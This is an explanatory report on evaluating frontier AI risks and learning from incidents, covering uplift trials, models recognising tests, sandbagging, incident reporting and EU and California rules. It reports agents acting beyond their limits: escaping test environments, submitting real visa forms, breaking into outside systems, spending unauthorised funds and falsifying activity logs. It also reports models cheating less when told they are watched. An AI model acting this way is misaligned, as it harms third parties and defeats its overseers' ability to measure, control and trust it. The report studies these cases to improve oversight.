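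*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at Oxford, describes capability scores as lower bounds because testers never know whether they have found the best way to use a model. It also warns that a model's abilities can be uneven, so a poor score on one task does not rule out a good one on a similar task.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer states which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches a capability threshold, before anyone knows the test result. For example, a developer might promise to check customers' identities and block requests for help with break-ins before releasing any model that finds the hidden file in half of all attempts. The developer decides while it has no finished product to sell, and outsiders can later check whether it kept its promise. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many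 of its tests under two thresholds, High and Critical, in areas that include biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The researchers asked 527 people with little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model to help them and others had only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers had decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions of old ones.

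The model crossed this threshold only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained it on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and the model scored below the thresholds when it was tested again. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades reflect what experts thought would work.

The same study also shows how much the findings depend on the choice of threshold. Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, so all four types passed the team's 10% mark for this measure. Amazon would have found four serious problems if it had looked only at the quality of the instructions, but it found one when it compared the results with what people could do using the internet.

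Safeguards can take months to build, so a threshold is more useful if a model crosses it some time before becoming dangerous. METR (2026), a US organisation that tests frontier models, advises companies to have safeguards ready before a study finds they are urgently needed.

### When models outgrow the test

Low scores used to give companies some reassurance, because a model that knew less than biologists about laboratory problems was unlikely to help anyone very much. But METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturated benchmarks cannot rule out a risk, but they also cannot establish one,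 because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

Benchmarks can overstate ability at ordinary work too. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This is only weak reassurance about misuse, since a criminal might accept much worse work than an employer would.

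### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

A more direct test is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare what they can do. Researchers call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always support.

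Two studies from February 2026 reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices solve biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants had to work out the methods themselves. In both studies, the AI group could use several of the best models of 2025.

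| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Assignment | Random for 47; the other 10 alternated between AI and no AI | Random |
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Main result | People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% of people with AI finished the three core tasks, against 6.6% without |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

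Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four computer benchmarks that had expert results. In the laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the main result. METR reports that this surprised most specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, presents predictions from a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

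The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little, though they may not have helped at all.

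*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues in November 2026, suggests that hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach, explains only part of the gap between the two studies. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the laboratory tasks. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, so bad planning had stopped many people before their manual skill mattered.

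Some of that planning came from the models, which frequently gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a developer can't use the 2025 trial to argue that a current model is safe. The trial is still useful as a baseline because it measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

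Weak elicitation affected both studies. In the computer study, the AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. METR notes that 40% of participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. People more used to working with AI might get more from the same model.

The two ratios also measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user, because an organised group can combine better information with skills and equipment that a lone novice lacks. Experts are harder to study than novices because, as METR points out, they are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

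Good trials are also slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks in between. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial showed that a model was dangerous, unless it had already published the model's parameters.

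Small trials are easier to fit into a release schedule but provide less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's new model or a competitor's. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant, that the study covered only one pathogen, and that it did not test in a laboratory whether the plans would work.

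### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model does in a test what it would do in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

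Asking a model whether it was in a test measures whether it can recognise one, which is different from whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. What a model writes is a poor guide to whether it has such thoughts. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each session whether they had been in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so anyone counting only the remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

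Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes newer figures showing that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test recognition were connected to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that these figures don't show how a model's choices would have differed if it had believed the situation was real.

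*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model cheats less when told it is being tested. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The added sentence cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. It made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without the sentence and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task. But if a developer's own tests were as easy to recognise as this task was with the added sentence, the developer would see only about a fifth of the cheating.

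Other evidence is less worrying. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in the paper's test environments, though it treats this as a lower bound. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

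Sometimes a developer cannot use the results at all. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognised the tests. The company did not trust them to show what the model would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Underperforming on purpose

A model may behave better in a test, which distorts measurements of its propensities. It may also lower its capability scores by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites van der Weij and colleagues' finding that frontier models can selectively underperform on dangerous tasks while doing as well as usual on everything else.

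A model can underperform on capability evaluations without scheming. Taylor and colleagues explain that a developer could cause this by accident, for instance by training a model not to refuse requests, which might teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. Someone with bad intentions could also train a model to fail the tests that would trigger stronger safeguards.

Crude sandbagging is easy to notice. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives about 25%, so a model that scores 5% almost certainly knows many of the answers. *Option-Order Randomisation* describes an experiment in which researchers told a small model to do badly. The model chose answers mostly by their position in the list, which left a visible pattern. But a more capable model could imitate a weaker model's scores, and in an earlier auditing game this made it impossible to detect sandbagging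 from scores alone.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers run the hospital agent 1,000 times and it never breaks into a restricted system. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. When there are many runs and no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound.

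A rate of 0.3% may sound low, but a popular agent could run 10 million times a day.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true number of failures might be zero. The test can't distinguish a harmless agent from one that fails thousands of times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need a test as large as three days of real use, with no failures.

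The bound also depends on conditions that real tests often violate. Anthropic's tests of Haiku 4.5 consisted of many similar variants of three basic scenarios. If a model always behaves the same way within a scenario, 1,000 runs spread over three scenarios contain no more information than three runs. The upper bound is then 63%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real use. Similarly, if the agent recognises 900 of the 1,000 runs as tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%.

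Repeating the same tests does not fix either problem. A developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from testing new situations, and it could use records of real tasks to make those situations harder to recognise as tests.

### What outside evaluators can measure

At the end of 2026, independent evaluators can measure what many models can do in controlled conditions, and are getting better at measuring how the test affects the result. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack a practice network when instructed to, and it can also measure how easily models recognise tests. METR can check some of a company's conclusions. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of the models' ability to do AI research. Epoch AI can compare models on benchmarks and on samples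 of real work.

None of these results gives the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on who uses the model, what access they have and how well potential victims defend themselves. An evaluator may have evidence about one step of a risk model and none about the others.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers without special access could not evaluate it. They could test Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards passed some questions to an older model, including about 8% of tasks in an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Another company, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity. The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards respond to dangerous topics, but they do not show how much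 the underlying model could help a criminal who got past the safeguards.

### Testing during training and before internal use

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Time is one constraint because, according to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a model repeatedly, starting with estimates before training and continuing after release.

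Tests during training would give a company more time to prepare safeguards. They could also help it deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. If a model's behaviour improves at the same point in training as it starts to recognise tests, its developer has a reason to distrust the improvement.

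An early test can show that a model has already crossed a threshold, but it cannot show that the finished model will stay below it, because the finished model will probably be more capable. Tools and methods that people develop after release can also add to the model's abilities. Repeated testing costs money and delays training, so it makes sense to run cheap tests often and save expensive ones for models that come close to a threshold.

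A company's own staff may use a model before the public can. Their version may have fewer restrictions than the one most customers get, and it may have access to the company's code and computers. If evaluations take place only before public release, the company may have exposed itself to a hazard for weeks without measuring it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a separate section on internal deployment.

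Capability evaluations themselves need safeguards. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A model being tested on whether it can break into computers has both a reason to try and the tools to do it. The developer therefore has to make sure before the first run that the model cannot reach real computers.

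## What can be learned from incidents and near misses?

Incidents can reveal hazards that tests miss because nobody thought of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that caused real harm or could have done so, and uses "near miss" for events that could have caused harm but did not. People can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident, without the harm, if somebody notices it.

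In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised. Many of these incidents happened during tests, when an agent meant to stay in a practice environment reached the real internet.

### From an event to a changed safeguard

One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real visa application on a live State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It did this once in May and nineteen more times in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department had not processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered.

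Several things have to happen before an event like this makes AI safer:

1. Somebody detects it. If Anthropic had noticed the first form in May and fixed the cause, it could have prevented the other nineteen.
2. They report it to people who can act, such as the State Department, which can discard the applications.
3. The developer preserves the records, including which version of the model was running, what it could see and what it did.
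4. Investigators look for causes. Here they would probably include the broken practice page, the open internet connection and the model's tendency to finish a task by any available route.
5. The developer shares the lesson, so that other companies can check their own practice sites.
6. It changes a safeguard and checks that the change works. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing.

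The choice of safeguard depends on how far back investigators trace the causes of an incident. Cutting off internet access during tests prevents further incidents with visa forms, but customers' agents often need the internet, so the tendency to overstep could still cause trouble after release.

A case from OpenAI shows why the search for causes may have to include training. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal model that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model graded the first one's work and marked some of its answers correct. A grader that rewards such behaviour can make it more common, and investigators who studied only the website would miss this. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading,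 and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour.

### How late developers noticed

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anthropic had similar delays.

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Developer found it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into an outside company's system during a test | January | August | September |
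| An OpenAI model spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it | June | September | October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | October |

Companies that discover an incident don't always report it promptly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

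Outsiders sometimes publish an AI incident before the developer does. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the episode, which it had not previously disclosed, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six cases under those rules later that month.

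Developers are slow to find incidents partly because they have so many records to search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. A fourth was in a set of relevant records that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It used a simple filter to select the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

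The wider scan found all four known cases, which is only mildly reassuring. A scan that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the people who designed this one already knew what those four looked like.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour. Besides submitting forms, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

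None of these counts shows which company has the safest models. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of records will probably find more misbehaviour than one that searches a few thousand, even if its models misbehave less often.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

To help aviation learn from near misses, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report things that nearly went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the regulator to urgent hazards, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

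People who report have some protection. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, although this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

This system would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot usually knows when two aircraft have come too close, but an AI developer may not know that its agent has broken into a website until someone searches the logs. Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous, because there are only a few frontier developers and many readers could guess which one filed a report. Finally, pilots mainly worry about the regulator, which can promise leniency, while an AI company may also fear lawsuits from people the regulator does not control.

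Aviation's voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. If the number of reports doubles, there may be twice as many near misses, or people may have become more willing to report them. The reports are better for discovering that a problem exists and how it happens.

### What public databases count

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the press. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found only a few independent incident databases, which rely mainly on news and other public reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where people submit reports and editors group those about the same event. It mostly covers tangible harm from systems already in use, so it is a poor guide to what happens in developers' test environments.

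The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles and classify them, labelling some "incidents" and others "hazards". For example, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) covers a company's warning about its future models. The AI-generated explanation classifies it as a hazard because harm was plausible but had not occurred. This differs from Guide 51, where a hazard is a source of harm rather than an event in the news. Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers a laboratory finding. Counting every entry as an accident would therefore overstate the number of accidents.

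The opposite mistake, under-reporting, is probably much larger. The method used earlier to estimate missed hazards also works for incidents. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents and another lists 150, with 30 in both. The first database contains 20% of the second one's incidents, so the estimated total is 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000. Together the databases list 320, so about 680 are missing from both.

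As with lists of hazards, the estimate will be too low if the lists are not independent. Two databases that rely on the press will both include the most widely reported incidents. If this raised the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimate would fall to 500, even though the actual number of incidents had not changed.

Some incidents also have no chance of appearing on either list, as was the case for months with the posts on the German wiki. If journalists hear of only one incident in ten, the databases could still contain 200 and 150 entries with 30 in common, but the estimate of 1,000 would cover only the incidents that journalists could have found, and the true total would be 10,000. Comparing a press-based list with developers' confidential records would give a better estimate, because the two miss different incidents.

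### Who has to report what

Legal duties could fill some of these gaps, but the main laws cover only severe events.

| Place | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
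| New York and Illinois | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Begins in 2027 |
| US federal government | Incidents in which an agent crosses its operator's limits, and near misses | Immediately, according to the White House | Voluntary guidance, with no clear legal duty |

The Hugging Face breach tested the first two of these regimes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing in August, a California official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. The law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

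| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury | No, because nobody died or was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | No, because the harm was far smaller |
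| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, for the same reason as the first |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The last kind comes closest, because the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local explains the state's position by saying that the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. But the wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. So one could argue that the breach qualified, although someone would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in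 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office, but it isn't clear that it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident centres on death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office found OpenAI's account insufficient and began its own inquiry. Europe therefore learned more than California did, though partly because OpenAI chose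 to report.

New York's law shortens the reporting deadline but does little to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the law also gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and that rules based on the computing power used in training cannot account for agents. They want reporting duties to extend to the businesses that deploy models, since the developer of an open-weight model may never hear about an accident.

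The US federal government moved towards a broader definition in October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers any case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It excludes cases mainly caused by an attacker's instructions. In the earlier hospital example, it would therefore cover the agent that breaks in while fetching a file but not the model that obeys a criminal.

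The guidance also covers near misses. It recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These steps cover much more of the process of learning from an incident than a rule that only requires companies to notify the government. But the guidance is voluntary, so it may have the least effect on the companies that most need it.

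### Seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, made seven recommendations. The table pairs each with a 2026 case that illustrates the problem it addresses.

| Recommendation | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | The visa forms did no known harm, so state laws would probably not cover them |
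| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI decided what outside investigators of the breach could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Outsiders had to piece together the wiki posts from its edit history |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic could find a January break-in in August because it still had the records |
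| Test "safe harbour" rules that encourage candid, early reporting | California sued OpenAI after the company had disclosed the breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Agents from several companies got into outside systems during tests |

Independent investigation may be the most important of these for finding causes. OpenAI allowed the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but only for an 18-day period. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could explain much of what the agents did but could not say whether managers had missed earlier warnings, even though a company's decisions can also be a cause.

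Developers already have a voluntary way to share some lessons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies use it. An agent that files a visa form unprompted also doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories.

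### Burden, lawsuits and trivial reports

Broader reporting would cost money. Writing a report may take an engineer a few hours, but storing and searching hundreds of millions of records takes much more work, and the records may contain private information. These are good reasons to exempt small developers from some duties, but weaker reasons to exempt the largest companies, which need many of the same records to find out what their own agents are doing. Matias and Zhang suggest building shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper.

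Legal exposure is a harder problem. A candid report may describe which safeguard failed, when engineers learned of it and what they did next. Hoefer points out that these details would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but also anyone trying to sue the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Other companies may therefore decide to write less down.

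IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape liability for its own negligence by reporting it, leaving the victims to bear the losses. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report itself as evidence but let victims prove their case in other ways. Aviation rules similarly limit protection by excluding accidents and crimes. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but does not prevent lawsuits.

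Officials might also receive more reports than they can read. California's Office of Emergency Services has said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Suppose an agent runs 10 million times a day and crosses a boundary once in a million runs. If every crossing were reported, there would be 3,650 reports a year, which about eight full-time officials could review at half a day each. If the agent crossed a boundary once in 10,000 runs, there would be 365,000 reports, and reviewing them would take about 830 officials.

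The objection is therefore strong against requiring a separate report for every minor event, but much weaker against reporting near misses in general, since a developer could send counts of familiar events and write full reports only for serious or new ones. Officials would still have to check some of the counts, because a developer might mistake a new kind of event for a familiar one. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

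### When the first event is a catastrophe

Even perfect reporting can warn of a catastrophe only if smaller events come first. Suppose a hazard causes, on average, *k* detectable near misses for every catastrophe, at steady rates and in random order. The chance that a catastrophe comes before any near miss is then 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), which is 1% if there are 99 near misses per catastrophe and 50% if there is one.

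If developers notice only a tenth of the 99 near misses, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the first near miss they notice rises from 1% to about 9%. The chance that it comes before they have improved a safeguard is higher still, because they need time to investigate and make the change.

Incident reporting is most useful for hazards that often cause minor incidents. Agents overstepping their instructions seem to be one such hazard, since the 2026 cases included many warnings that did little harm. Other hazards may produce few warnings. Someone planning a biological attack with a model's help has good reason to hide failed attempts, and a model that behaved well until it could succeed at something harmful might leave no near misses to report.

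## What do laws and company frameworks require developers to identify?

The European Union and California require developers to assess severe risks before they release a model, and many large AI companies have published their own safety frameworks. Most of these laws and frameworks name some hazards in advance. They differ in whether developers must also search for unlisted hazards, and in what happens if they don't.

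### Binding law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk, for instance to public health or security, that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

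These duties are binding, but CSET finds the Act relatively vague about how to carry them out. The European Commission's Code of Practice supplies the detail, and signing it is voluntary. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. However, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the Code's own objectives, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta said in 2025 that it would, must satisfy the Act in some other way.

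### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The Code has a chapter on safety and security, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Companies that sign must always consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
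- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company also has to look for other systemic risks. If the developer in the hospital example wanted to sell its model in Europe, it would list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When making this list, it would have to consider general research, known incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It would then study the nature and sources of each risk, including the capabilities, propensities and affordances described earlier, and decide which risks are systemic.

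That decision can greatly narrow the search. Suppose the developer lists the risk that patients will follow confident but false medical advice. Much weaker models also give false advice, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The risk would then not count as systemic, and the chapter would require nothing further. The developer can't exclude any of the four named risks this way.

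For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur. It then analyses the risk, partly through open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and estimates its probability and severity. The chapter calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios without giving a figure, but it treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Even 20 days may be hard to fit into the short gap METR describes between finishing a model and releasing it.

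The company must then decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable capability levels in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may use different criteria for other risks where capability levels don't fit. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable, for instance by restricting access or adding safeguards. It then starts again from identification, as in the loop version of the argument for identifying hazards first.

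CSET points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept, although they must do so in advance.

The chapter also lets a company skip outside evaluation for a given risk if a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different scenario, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other known reason to think the risk has grown. A company that overlooks a new scenario might therefore not bring in the outside evaluators who could have noticed it. The benchmark condition limits this problem, because a model that is clearly more capable does not qualify.

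### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains how enforcement can escalate. The Commission starts with a formal request for information, which a company must answer. If the company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask the company to take specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

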